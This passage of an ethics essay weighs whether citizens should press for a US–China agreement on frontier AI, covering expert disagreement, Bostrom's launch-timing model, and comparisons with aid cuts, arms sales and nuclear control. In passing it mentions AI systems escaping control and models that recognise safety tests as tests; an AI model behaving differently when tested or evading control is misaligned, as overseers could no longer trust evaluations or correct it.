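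Collins and Lawford-Smith hold that a person must act to prevent a harm only if enough others are willing to do the same, and that until then she should signal that she is willing if they are. Hindriks objects that if the duty to act appears only after everyone has signalled, it can't explain why anyone must signal first, and that waiting may take too long. The delay is a serious drawback for frontier AI, which could change a great deal in the time it takes to build a movement.

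Hindriks suggests instead that a person must act once she has a good enough chance of helping to prevent the harm, and he doesn't think the chance need be high. He leaves "good enough" vague, but a lower chance can reasonably suffice when more lives are at stake and the effort is small. By that standard, the nurse needn't wait for a national movement before she writes.

In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson explains why people who let a preventable disaster happen may all be at fault even if none of them could have stopped it alone. Roughly, a group shares a duty to solve a problem if its members would solve it by caring about it as much as morality can demand of them. Someone who knows about the problem, could easily help and has nothing similarly important to do is at least somewhat to blame for doing nothing. The nurse can therefore ask whether someone who cared enough about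 the people at risk would write the letter, even if it won't be decisive. Such a person would still want to know whether letters work, since caring about people includes caring about what helps them.

### Where the climate comparison fails

Almost everyone in a rich country emits carbon, but only a few thousand people build frontier AI. This weakens arguments that base a duty on a person's own contribution to the harm. Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, adapts Collins's idea to harms that arise when many people's separate acts add up. In Kahn's version, people who contribute to such a harm must work towards institutions that can prevent it, because they will otherwise go on contributing. The nurse contributes to global warming whenever she drives to work, but her contribution to the AI race is far more remote. Collins's version fits her case better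 because it requires only that people could help.

The difference also leaves the nurse with fewer alternatives. A person who worries about the climate can drive less, and Collins cites an estimate that the average American could offset a lifetime's emissions for $12,000. The nurse can't buy an offset for the risk of losing control of AI, and she has no training run to cancel. Mimicking duties therefore require almost nothing of her, though she could still help directly by giving money to safety research. Freiman's parallel is also somewhat weaker here. He can tell a driver who refuses to cut her emissions that she has no better reason to campaign, but the nurse isn't excusing herself from any private sacrifice.

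One driver's emissions are tiny beside those of billions of other people, whereas a deal on frontier AI depends mainly on two governments, and far fewer people are pressing them. If 10,000 campaigners could achieve what the calculation assumed would take 100,000, each one's average share would be ten times as large. However, partial success on AI is sometimes worth less. Every coal plant that closes reduces emissions a little, but a ban on superintelligence that leaves out one leading developer may achieve almost nothing.

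The comparison holds best for an engineer at a company that builds these systems, because she has work she could stop doing. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument also applies to her in its original form, because the company will probably replace her if she resigns.

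## What should a citizen do when experts disagree about the risk and the remedy?

A letter that might change policy might also make it worse, so the nurse in Ohio has to decide what to ask her senator for. People who have studied AI for years would give her conflicting advice. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen, whether coordination would make it less likely, and which agreement states should seek. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, since someone can think the danger is enormous and expect every treaty to fail, or think it is small and still want a hotline.

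### What the experts disagree about

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, which estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can.

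Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both think society needs a workable plan for such a change.

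Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. His dismissal now looks too hasty, because Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

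The forecasters' own estimates have also shifted. At the end of 2025 they moved their dates later, and Kokotajlo gave "around 2030". In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they now infer from METR's figures. Honest forecasters revise in both directions, but a citizen should be wary of a request that makes sense only if this month's date is right.

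People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether coordination would reduce it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make such powerful systems safe. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. Developers might move to less careful countries, or armed forces might continue development under an exemption. If the pause came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. China has already rejected Dario Amodei's call to slow down, according to a headline listed in Doom Debates' *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. But Amodei's call included controls on chip exports, so the rejection is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer without them.

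Third, experts disagree about what form an agreement should take. Christiano wants to pause progress in frontier algorithms until security and safety techniques catch up. Miotti wants a ban. Bostrom sees more promise in limited deals, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. Christiano's pause would be harder to check than Bostrom's, since it covers research as well as training runs.

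### Does ignorance cancel the duty?

Huemer (2012) would advise the nurse not to write the letter. In his paper *In Praise of Passivity*, he argues that voters, activists and leaders often don't know basic facts that bear on their choices, and that even experts can't predict well what a policy will do. He considers only the simplest and least controversial political claims reliable. Since people who intervene without a precise understanding of a social problem are likely to do more harm than good, he concludes that the best advice is very often to stop trying to solve such problems.

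In *Polluting the Polls*, Jason Brennan makes the related argument that nobody has to vote, just as nobody has to become a surgeon, but anyone who votes should do it well. He thinks most citizens form their political beliefs out of ignorance or bias and together vote for harmful policies, so they should abstain. Abstaining takes no effort, while becoming well informed would take years of studying economics and other social science, which people may reasonably prefer to spend on medicine or the violin.

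Brennan believes that one bad vote does almost no harm, so he bases the duty to abstain on fairness. He thinks careless voters act unfairly, much like people who pollute freely while others restrain themselves to keep the air clean. But he probably underestimates the harm. In his example, $33 billion depends on an election, but the formula he uses makes a single vote's expected effect vanishingly small because it assumes that the probability of each person's vote is known exactly. If the chance of one vote deciding the election is 1 in 60 million, as Gelman and colleagues estimate, a bad vote would have an expected cost of $550. A careless letter about a treaty could also do harm.

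These arguments count against careless politics on every side, including careless opposition to a treaty. They aren't reasons to leave things as they are, because a government that lets companies build whatever they like has also made a choice, and its citizens live with the results. If Huemer is right that interventions nobody understands tend to do harm, then creating superintelligence looks like an especially reckless intervention.

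A citizen can also leave the technical part to others. Brennan discusses a proposal by the political philosopher Thomas Christiano that citizens should choose the ends of government and experts the means, as passengers choose a ship's destination and the captain steers. Brennan objects that in real elections voters choose policies as well as ends. But a citizen can limit a letter to ends. The nurse can write that she doesn't want any company to release a dangerous system without outside checks, and that she wants the government to seek the same from China, without saying how inspectors should count chips.

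A citizen still has to decide which experts to trust. It helps to ask how their past forecasts turned out, what they stand to gain, and whether people with different interests agree with them. She should also ask what they are experts in. Someone who builds AI may know a lot about how fast it will improve but little about whether China would keep a treaty. Practical experience also has limits. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) includes an objection from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. His experience is good evidence about the tools he uses, but weaker evidence about systems that companies haven't released.

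Governments shouldn't wait for the experts to agree if that could mean acting too late, because they can't recall a system that has escaped control. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but this danger is much smaller for steps that a government can easily undo or revise, such as setting up a hotline or writing a test.

Brennan himself allows that people might have a duty to vote rationally if the survival of a well-functioning democracy depended on more of them doing so. If Kokotajlo is right that a few people with an army of superhuman AIs could end American democracy, Brennan's exception may apply. Huemer's warning is still a good reason to be modest about complicated proposals, but few political claims are simpler or less controversial than the claim that the American and Chinese governments should be able to telephone each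 other after an AI accident.

### Can people have duties to work against each other?

Careful citizens will still disagree. John Rawls thought this was normal in a free society, because evidence is often complex, important concepts are vague, and people's experiences lead them to weigh the same values differently. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher think reasonable disagreement is a serious problem for any collective duty to promote just institutions. If each citizen must do a part, someone has to say what that part is. Requiring everyone to work for one particular treaty would ignore the disagreement, but requiring people to work for whatever they reasonably think best would oblige some to promote a ban and others to prevent it, which seems to make the collective duty incoherent.

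Limiting the duty to basic matters on which reasonable people agree wouldn't help much. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher point out that people who agree there is a right to abortion can still disagree about which institutions should provide it. Similarly, everyone can agree that AI shouldn't kill them and still disagree about how much computing power a developer may use.

They also consider a weaker duty to protest against unjust institutions without having to create better ones, as citizens may have to protest against an unjust war. Citizens could fulfill this duty without agreeing on the design of a treaty. But a protest against the AI race that proposes no alternative gives officials little guidance, and they might respond by negotiating a treaty or by trying to win the race sooner.

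The problem is less serious if individuals, rather than the citizenry as a whole, hold the duty. Two members of a hiring panel who disagree may each be obliged to argue for the candidate they think is better. At least one of them is wrong, but neither has failed in a duty, provided they both read the applications. Schwenkenbecher's conditions for a joint duty probably rule out a joint duty to seek a ban while people disagree about it so much, but they might allow a joint duty to set up a hotline.

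### The case for hurrying

A doctor who treats people with Alzheimer's disease might believe that superintelligence could cure them, and that a long ban would kill more people than it saved. Bostrom makes a careful version of this argument, comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine from a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about another 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

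(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below 33%.

Governments could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion *g* every year. His formula for the best launch date implies that it is worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

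(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50%.

The model overstates the harm of short delays. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 62 million a year. With the actual death rate, the formula implies that waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, though the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

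Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions. He expects safety research to progress fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. Many of his scenarios therefore favour an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people alive today, so they leave out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. In the forum version, Bostrom stresses that the best date overall depends on other important factors, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

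The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient accepts a risk for herself, but a few companies and governments would accept this one for everybody, including a healthy teenager who would rather wait. The doctor can reply that a ban would also bind her patients without their consent. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and thinks old, sick or poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch.

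If the doctor has looked into the question honestly, she has the same kind of reason to campaign against a decades-long ban as others have to campaign for one. But her view gives her no reason to campaign against coordination in general. In Bostrom's models, safety tests are valuable because good results allow an earlier launch and bad ones give a warning. He also thinks a short pause that both countries agreed to and verified might be useful. So the doctor ought to oppose the ban, but she could sensibly support shared testing.

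A retired air force officer who fears that restraint would hand power to China has good reason to oppose a pause by the United States alone, or a treaty that nobody can check. He also has good reason to support research on inspections, because it might show whether he could rely on China's promises. If the research failed, he would have a stronger case against the treaty.

Sincerity isn't enough for either the doctor or the officer. If the doctor had read only Bostrom, or the officer had never asked whether inspections could work, they would have a duty to find out more before they had a duty to campaign.

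### Choosing among four requests

The nurse, who is still undecided, could ask for a hotline, public money for research on verification, shared testing standards or a ban on superintelligence. Since she can't tell which of four views is right, she scores each request from −10 to 10 for the good it would do on each view if governments granted it. The scores are invented, but the reasons for them come from the arguments above.

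| Request | Danger is near and only a ban will work | Long delays cost too many lives | A rival would cheat | Ordinary regulation is enough | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification research | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Shared testing | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ban on superintelligence | 10 | −6 | −8 | −5 | −2.25 |

The hotline does a little good on every view. Presidents Trump and Xi have already promised one, so the nurse would mainly be asking them to get it working. Verification research helps people who want a ban, people who want a short pause and people who expect cheating, but it would waste money if ordinary regulation is enough. Shared testing also does well across the table, provided governments act on the results. Bostrom warns that rules can turn into "safety theater", where companies fill in forms and the danger stays the same.

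Only the case for the ban depends on a single view. The ban scores higher than verification research if the nurse is more than 57% confident that the danger is near and nothing less will work, and divides her remaining confidence equally among the other three views. If she gives a ban that prevents extinction a score of 30, the threshold falls to 24%. Someone with good reasons for that much confidence isn't unreasonable to campaign for a ban now.

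A request can be safe whichever expert is right and still do too little. If Christiano is right, a hotline won't be nearly enough. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 date allows, or if it fails when events take longer. Hotlines and tests would still work if events took longer, but they may need more time than a 2027 date allows.

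Verification research is a better option, because a government that has learned how to inspect data centres can agree to a pause more quickly if it needs one. The nurse could also ask the American government to settle with China now which test results would make both of them halt a training run. Such an agreement would delay very little if the danger is distant, and the two governments wouldn't have to start negotiating during an emergency if it is near. The agreement would still depend on tests that some models can already recognise as tests.

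### What the nurse owes when she is unsure

In the table, the best request the nurse can make without further information scores 2.25 on average. If she could find out which view was true and choose accordingly, her average would be 4.25. Reading won't make her certain, but the difference is a reason to learn something before she writes. The political theorist Vanderheiden discusses Daniel Dennett's argument that people in earlier generations had no duties to distant strangers because they could hardly have known about them. That argument doesn't excuse someone who can read Bostrom and the AI Futures Project in an evening.

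This duty to inquire is limited. Citizens don't have to become experts, and someone who is caring for a sick child may leave the subject to others, as long as she doesn't campaign for a position based on a guess. A person with a few hours to spare should read the best case against the view she finds most attractive and decide in advance what would change her mind. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, she should trust the shortest forecasts less. If American and Chinese inspectors run a successful trial, anyone worried about cheating should worry less. If safety research stalls, anyone who favors an early launch should check whether her argument still holds.

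In the meantime, the nurse should start with the requests that make sense under most of these views. She can ask her senator whether the incident line is working yet, who is paying for research on inspections, and what test result would lead the government to stop a company from releasing a model. If he can't answer one of these questions, she can write about it next.

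## How strong is the duty beside the other demands of an ethical foreign policy?

A senator who receives the nurse's letter about AI will also receive letters asking him to restore foreign aid, block a weapons sale or end a war. Most of these also concern people abroad whose lives depend partly on what the United States does. The nurse may have a duty to write about AI but a stronger one to write about another issue.

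### What an ethical foreign policy asks for

On 12 May 1997, days after Labour won power, the new Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, announced that British foreign policy would have "an ethical dimension". Cornwell (1997), in *Mission possible*, quotes Cook as saying that the national interest "cannot be defined only by narrow realpolitik", and wonders whether Britain would give up business to less squeamish competitors. Newspapers soon shortened Cook's phrase to "ethical foreign policy". According to Human Rights Watch's *Cook's Enduring Legacy*, Cook loathed the short version because the longer one gave him more flexibility.

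He soon needed it. Britain was Indonesia's biggest arms supplier, about 200,000 British jobs depended on the arms industry, and the Indonesian army was brutally suppressing an independence movement in East Timor. Cook let the previous government's export licences stand, and people in Britain saw pictures of Indonesian forces beating pro-democracy demonstrators with British-made equipment. Wheeler and Dunne conclude in *Good international citizenship* that Britain put selfish economic advantage ahead of human rights. Cook did better when he fought for the International Criminal Court and helped end the practice of ignoring indicted war criminals in Bosnia, neither of which threatened British exports.

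Wheeler and Dunne judge Britain by the idea of the *good international citizen*, which Gareth Evans developed as Australia's foreign minister. Such a state supports common rules, works through international institutions and takes the welfare of people abroad seriously. Evans thought this was in a country's own interest too, because others return its help and trust it more. For cases where interests conflict, Wheeler and Dunne borrow a rule from the theorist Andrew Linklater that a state need not sacrifice its vital security but must put international order ahead of minor national advantages. They add human rights to what must come ahead of such advantages. Arms contracts are good for trade but hardly vital to security, so by this rule Britain should have refused to supply arms to Indonesia.

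In The Sydney Morning Herald's *The Case for Decency* (2022), Evans sets four benchmarks for a good international citizen: generous aid, respect for human rights, efforts to prevent war and atrocities and to help refugees, and action on pandemics, global warming and nuclear war. Campaigners usually demand much the same of their governments, asking them to fight no unjust wars, sell no arms to abusers, give aid, cut emissions, take in refugees and limit the most dangerous weapons. Americans face several of these demands at once. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, and in November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to withdraw American forces, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

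Evans doesn't mention AI, but the dangers an agreement on frontier AI would address could easily be added to his already long list of great risks.

Realists, who think power and security should guide foreign policy, object to most of that list. Henry Kissinger warned that the world is too dangerous for governments to promote their values. President Carter's attempt to put human rights first in the 1970s failed when relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Gaskarth (2020), in *Communitarian foreign policy*, objects more gently, arguing that a government's main ethical duty is to its own citizens. He says people who think everyone in the world has an equal claim struggle to explain which of countless needs a medium-sized country should meet. On his view, Britain may still give aid, partly because the public is proud of it, but ministers should always ask what it costs their own citizens and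 what those citizens get in return.

Neither objection weakens the case for coordinating on AI much. A realist can want an agreement with China for the sake of survival, as many realists wanted nuclear treaties with Moscow. A communitarian can point out that Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that preventing catastrophes was worth a great deal. People disagree about AI mainly over the facts. Hardly anyone disputes that children die of malaria, and the disagreement there is about whose job it is to help.

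Edyvane and Souter (2019), in *Good International Citizenship and Cosmopolitan Responsibilities to Protect*, describe three kinds of responsibility that a state has: to its citizens, to other states, and to human beings in general. Writers on good international citizenship don't rank these responsibilities. They hope governments can balance them, giving each fair consideration and as much weight as the others allow. Edyvane and Souter think this is sometimes impossible. A government may face a choice where every option wrongs somebody, a situation philosophers call "dirty hands".

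### Four ways for a duty to be strong

A duty can be strong in four senses. It is *stringent* if it overrides many other reasons. The duty not to steal is stringent, since a man may not take ten dollars from a colleague's coat to buy a mosquito net, even though the net would do more good. A duty has high *stakes* if much depends on fulfilling it, as when an engineer checks a dam. It is *demanding* if it can require great sacrifice, as a parent's duty to a sick child can. Finally, it has *priority* if it should be met first when time is short. An emergency room doctor treats a blocked airway before a cancer that may be just as deadly, because the patient who can't breathe will be dead in minutes.

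A duty can concern the survival of humanity without being strong in all these ways. The engineer's check of the dam may take only five minutes, even though lives depend on it. The stakes of frontier AI may likewise be enormous while the duty to speak up requires little of most people and gives way to ordinary obligations. Even when the subject is extinction, the nurse may not abandon a shift to attend a rally or lie to her senator about what experts believe.

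Governments face harder conflicts, and China's treatment of its own people is likely to cause one of them. According to Wheeler and Dunne, Western governments in the 1990s had a reason to limit their criticism of China's human rights record, because they needed its cooperation in the UN Security Council and against the spread of nuclear weapons. When Cook visited Beijing, he asked for the release of twelve dissidents, but he raised their cases only with junior officials. A government that wants China to sign an AI agreement will be tempted to limit its criticism too.

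Linklater's rule would permit some silence if the agreement protected vital security. Wheeler and Dunne add that a government must then openly defend its silence on those grounds, so that critics can ask whether speaking plainly would endanger anything. Even if it would, the dissidents would have a fair complaint. Edyvane and Souter want politicians in this position to act reluctantly, let opponents challenge them in public and offer amends to those they have harmed, which could include asylum for dissidents. An AI agreement might justify a softer speech in Beijing, but it could hardly justify helping with repression by selling the police equipment to track down critics.

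So a state's duty to coordinate overrides commercial advantage and justifies being somewhat less frank with other governments, but it does not justify taking part in their crimes. Whether a citizen should put coordination ahead of other causes is a separate question.

### Four causes, the same tests

Three other causes make useful comparisons: stopping arms sales to a government that uses the weapons on civilians, restoring American aid, and limiting nuclear weapons. Six tests apply to all of them.

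| Test | AI coordination | Arms sales | Foreign aid | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the state do? | Lets companies create a risk | Supplies the weapons | Withdraws help that people relied on | Creates the risk itself |
| How certain is the harm? | Very disputed | People are suffering it now | People are dying now, but nobody knows exactly how many | Unlikely in any one year, but well understood |
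| How large is it? | Possibly everyone | Varies, often hundreds or thousands of deaths | Probably hundreds of thousands of deaths a year | Possibly billions |
| Who bears it? | Everyone, including Americans | Civilians abroad | Poor people abroad, many of them children | Everyone, including Americans |
| Who is already acting? | A small, young movement | Human rights groups | Large charities and health groups | Long-established groups |
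| Will the chance pass? | Perhaps within a few years | Often, once the weapons arrive | Each year's budget is a new chance, but too late for some | No treaty now limits the largest arsenals |

With nuclear weapons, the American government creates the danger itself, because it owns the missiles and makes the threats. In an arms sale, it supplies weapons that someone else uses. Its responsibility is more disputed when it cuts aid. A government may stop giving aid, but it owes the people who depend on it time to find a replacement. Someone who holds a climber's rope and lets go halfway up has done more than fail to help. A defender of the cuts could say that the United States has only stopped helping, which is different from doing harm, but that would be more convincing if it had never given the aid. The Center for Global Development (2025), a think tank, reports that cancelled programmes had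 supported an estimated 2.3 million people on HIV drugs. The administration went from suspending most programmes to announcing mass cancellations in seven weeks.

The harm from arms sales is easier to establish than the benefit of refusing them. The pictures from Indonesia left little doubt about how its forces used British equipment, but a refusal might not have protected anyone, because another country might have sold Indonesia the same equipment. Cornwell observes that "nothing leaks like sanctions" when large orders are at stake. Wheeler and Dunne still want governments to refuse all arms to gross violators of human rights, whatever use the buyer declares, partly because this would give such regimes a reason to behave better. Refusing also keeps the seller from becoming complicit, even if it changes nothing else.

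### How many people will the aid cuts kill?

In March 2025 the US administration announced that it would cancel 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the agency that managed most American aid. The best-known estimate of the effect, from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), is about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The uncertainty range for the total is 8.5 to 19.7 million.

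The study covered 133 countries from 2001 to 2021. After adjusting for income, health spending and other differences, it found that countries with high USAID funding (at least $7.10 per person a year) had 15% lower mortality than countries with little or none. It then used this relationship to project deaths under two scenarios, one in which funding stays at its 2023 level and one in which it falls by 83% in 2025 and ends completely from 2026. The 14 million deaths are the difference between the two projections.

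Aid doesn't go to countries at random, so some of the 15% may reflect other things that changed at the same time. Still, the result implies that USAID prevented about 4.4 million deaths a year, which is roughly in line with the 3.3 million from another analysis cited in *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding*.

A bigger problem with quoting the 14 million today is that the second future hasn't fully happened, because Congress has kept funding global health. The Senate's bill for 2027 would give the State Department's health programmes $9.7 billion and the House's would give $8.8 billion, compared with $9.4 billion last year, according to *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026), an analysis by the health policy organisation KFF. The estimate is better read as a warning about what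 a complete withdrawal would do.

The Center for Global Development instead estimates deaths from the fall in aid spending. It divides that fall by the cost of saving a life, which it puts at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid, and gets between 500,000 and 1 million deaths in 2025, depending on whether it compares spending with 2023 or 2024. Asterisk's *Forecast Series* gives a very similar range, 483,000 to 1.14 million deaths in a year, for cuts to five programmes. The Center for Global Development admits that such numbers "remain guesswork" until someone collects data on the ground, but has little doubt that many people have died.

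Other donors have cut aid too. *One year on from dismantling of USAID, study projects that global aid* (Kent, 2026) reports a projected 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if all donors' recent cuts continue, and 22.6 million if the cuts deepen. An American official responded that the old system had created dependency and waste. That might be a good reason to design aid differently, but it doesn't help patients who can't get their drugs this month.

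These estimates are more reliable than forecasts about superintelligence. They differ severalfold, while informed people's estimates of the danger from AI range from almost zero to about 50 percent.

### Arsenals, rival campaigners and closing chances

Nuclear weapons fall between aid and AI in how much we know about the stakes. Great powers have never fought a nuclear war, so its probability is a judgement, but we know how it would kill people. Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at half that of AI. Controls weakened in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The two countries hold about 86% of the world's warheads.

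The joint statement from Shenzhen promises a dialogue between the United States, China and Russia on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests, as modest next steps, that all three countries warn one another before launching certain missiles and that China open a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. These steps closely resemble what people want from an AI incident line, and they involve two of the same governments. A citizen who cares about both causes could reasonably raise them in one letter.

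It is harder to judge how the number of people already acting affects the duty. Aid has large charities behind it, and groups such as Partners In Health follow the budget line by line. Campaigners have worked against nuclear weapons since the 1940s. The movement for AI agreements is much younger and smaller, so an extra volunteer there may matter more. But earlier campaigning can also make a new volunteer more effective. A nurse who visits a senator about aid may find that the office already knows the subject and that a campaigner can tell her which vote is coming. The first nurse to visit about AI may have to spend the meeting explaining what a training run is.

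The causes also differ in timing. Congress sets an aid budget every year, so a programme that loses funding in 2026 can regain it later, though too late for those who die in the meantime. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with 56 Senate seats, but President Trump will still be able to veto what they pass, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. Even winning a vote may not ensure that the money is spent as Congress intended. International Business Times UK's *Leaked State Department Budget Shows $888M Moving to US Firms* (2026) reports that Congress approved $607.5 million for family planning abroad and the administration plans to withhold or redirect about $605 million of it.

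Arms sales have natural deadlines, because a government can rarely take weapons back. Congress is now considering at least $3.8 billion in military aid for Israel, which Trump wants to end, according to JNS's *Senate includes Israel aid in funding bills*. Americans disagree bitterly about how Israel uses American weapons, so they will also disagree about whether this aid is comparable to the Indonesian sales. The deadline for AI is less clear. Governments have perhaps a year to prepare before AI takes over the work of AI researchers if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but if Erdil's median date of 2040 is closer, there is time to fight for next year's aid budget first.

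### Ten hours a month

Suppose the nurse in Ohio can spare ten hours a month. To compare the causes, she can first assume that every campaign works as well as the AI campaign in the earlier calculation, where 100,000 people raised the chance of success by one percentage point.

Ord's figures imply a chance of about 1% that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years, and about 0.5% for nuclear war. She supposes that either catastrophe would kill 5 billion people and that a good agreement would cut the risk by a fifth. For aid, success means Congress adopts the Senate's health budget instead of the House's. The difference is $900 million, which would save about 260,000 lives at the Center for Global Development's figure for the cost of saving a life. For arms, she imagines a sale that would lead to 1,000 deaths.

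| Cause | Lives saved if the campaign succeeds | Her average share |
|---|---|---|
| AI agreement | 10 million (in expectation) | 1 |
| Nuclear agreement | 5 million (in expectation) | 0.5 |
| Health aid for one year | 260,000 | 0.026 |
| One arms sale stopped | 1,000 | 0.0001 |

On these assumptions, an hour of her time is worth about 40 times as much spent on AI as on aid. But one of them, that all four campaigns are equally likely to work, is probably wrong. The aid decision is between two figures that committees have already written down, and her senator has a vote on it. An AI agreement needs the support of a president who often changes his mind and a Chinese government she can't influence, and it needs inspectors who don't exist yet. As a nurse, she also knows what happens to patients who stop their treatment, and a senator's staff may listen to her more readily about that than about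 computing power. If these differences make her campaigning more than 40 times as likely to work on aid as on AI, aid is the better use of her time. If the administration would refuse to spend half the money, that threshold rises to 80.

Her view of AI matters just as much. If she thinks Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high, her share of an AI agreement falls to 0.01 lives, and she should work on aid even if the campaigns are equally effective. If she agrees with Christiano's much more pessimistic estimate, hardly any plausible advantage in the aid campaign's effectiveness would make up the difference.

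Gaskarth's communitarian would count only American lives. About 4% of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe live in the United States, so her share for AI would be around 0.04 lives. Her share for aid would be close to zero. Someone who cares mainly about her compatriots therefore has more reason to put AI or nuclear weapons ahead of aid than someone who cares about everyone equally.

Stopping the arms sale comes last by a factor of about 10,000. Even if protests against a particular sale are a hundred times likelier to succeed, it is still far behind. Many thoughtful people would still put it first, which suggests that they care about more than the number of lives at stake.

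### Which cause comes first?

Those who would put AI first can make a good case from the table. They may grant that other causes matter but say that an AI catastrophe would also kill the children saved by aid and the villagers spared by a cancelled arms sale. The chance to agree on limits may be gone by 2030, while people will still be able to fight malaria and repression then. They can add that AI has too few campaigners for its importance. And since foreigners will bear most of the risk but can't vote in American elections, the few people who can speak up where the decisions are made should give their time to AI.

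Someone who puts known present wrongs first will reply that the calculation leaves out who is harming whom. A man standing on another man's hand should step off before he raises money for a hospital, even one that will treat a thousand hands. If American weapons are killing villagers, the villagers can demand that Americans stop supplying the weapons, and that demand doesn't depend on any estimate of probability. On some accounts of complicity, a citizen may share responsibility for such a wrong. Working on present wrongs also protects her from the common self-deception of using a distant, exciting danger as an excuse to ignore what her country is doing now.

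This reply works better for arms than for the other causes that compete with AI, because it depends on the government doing the harm. But the American government is arguably wronging people abroad over AI too, by putting them at risk like the man who keeps explosives in his shed. There will also always be present wrongs, so a rule that puts all of them first would mean that nobody ever works on preventing the next disaster.

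The third view is that the causes have no fixed order. Edyvane and Souter draw on philosophers such as Isaiah Berlin, who thought that equally serious values can conflict with no common measure to decide between them. Gaskarth starts from quite different premises but also says there is no formula for weighing the interests involved. A practical argument also supports this view. If all Americans followed the same ranking, one cause would have more volunteers than it could use and the others would have none. A country needs some people who know the aid budget and others who know how to inspect a data centre, and it can get them only if people choose different causes.

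The lack of a fixed order among these causes can easily become an excuse for doing whatever one finds most interesting, but some choices are still clearly better than others. Spending an evening helping to win a close vote on health aid does more good than spending it on the fiftieth petition for a hotline that two presidents have already promised. And someone who never works on any of these causes can't excuse that by saying philosophers haven't ranked them.

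The choice between the three views depends on whether, and at what rate, people can trade a wrong their own government is committing against a chance of preventing a larger disaster. If all deaths count equally, however they are caused, AI comes first, provided that the danger is real and campaigns have some chance of working. If no amount of prevention can outweigh taking part in a killing, the arms sale comes first. People who think both considerations count but that no exchange rate exists between them will have no fixed order of priority. Better forecasts could settle whether AI or aid comes first for someone who only counts lives, but they would not persuade someone who thinks the arms sale is a different kind of issue.

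Both of the stricter views have implications that are hard to accept. If lives were all that mattered, the United States could rightly accept a small reduction in AI risk in exchange for arming a government that was massacring a minority. If a government's part in wrongdoing always mattered more than saving lives, a citizen would have to spend years trying to stop a shipment of tear gas before she gave an hour to preventing nuclear war. It makes more sense to give great weight to a government's own part in serious wrongdoing, but to let something much larger override it. On this view, AI coordination is among the most important things a citizen can ask of her country's foreign policy, but someone who gives all her spare time to foreign aid instead has not failed in any duty.

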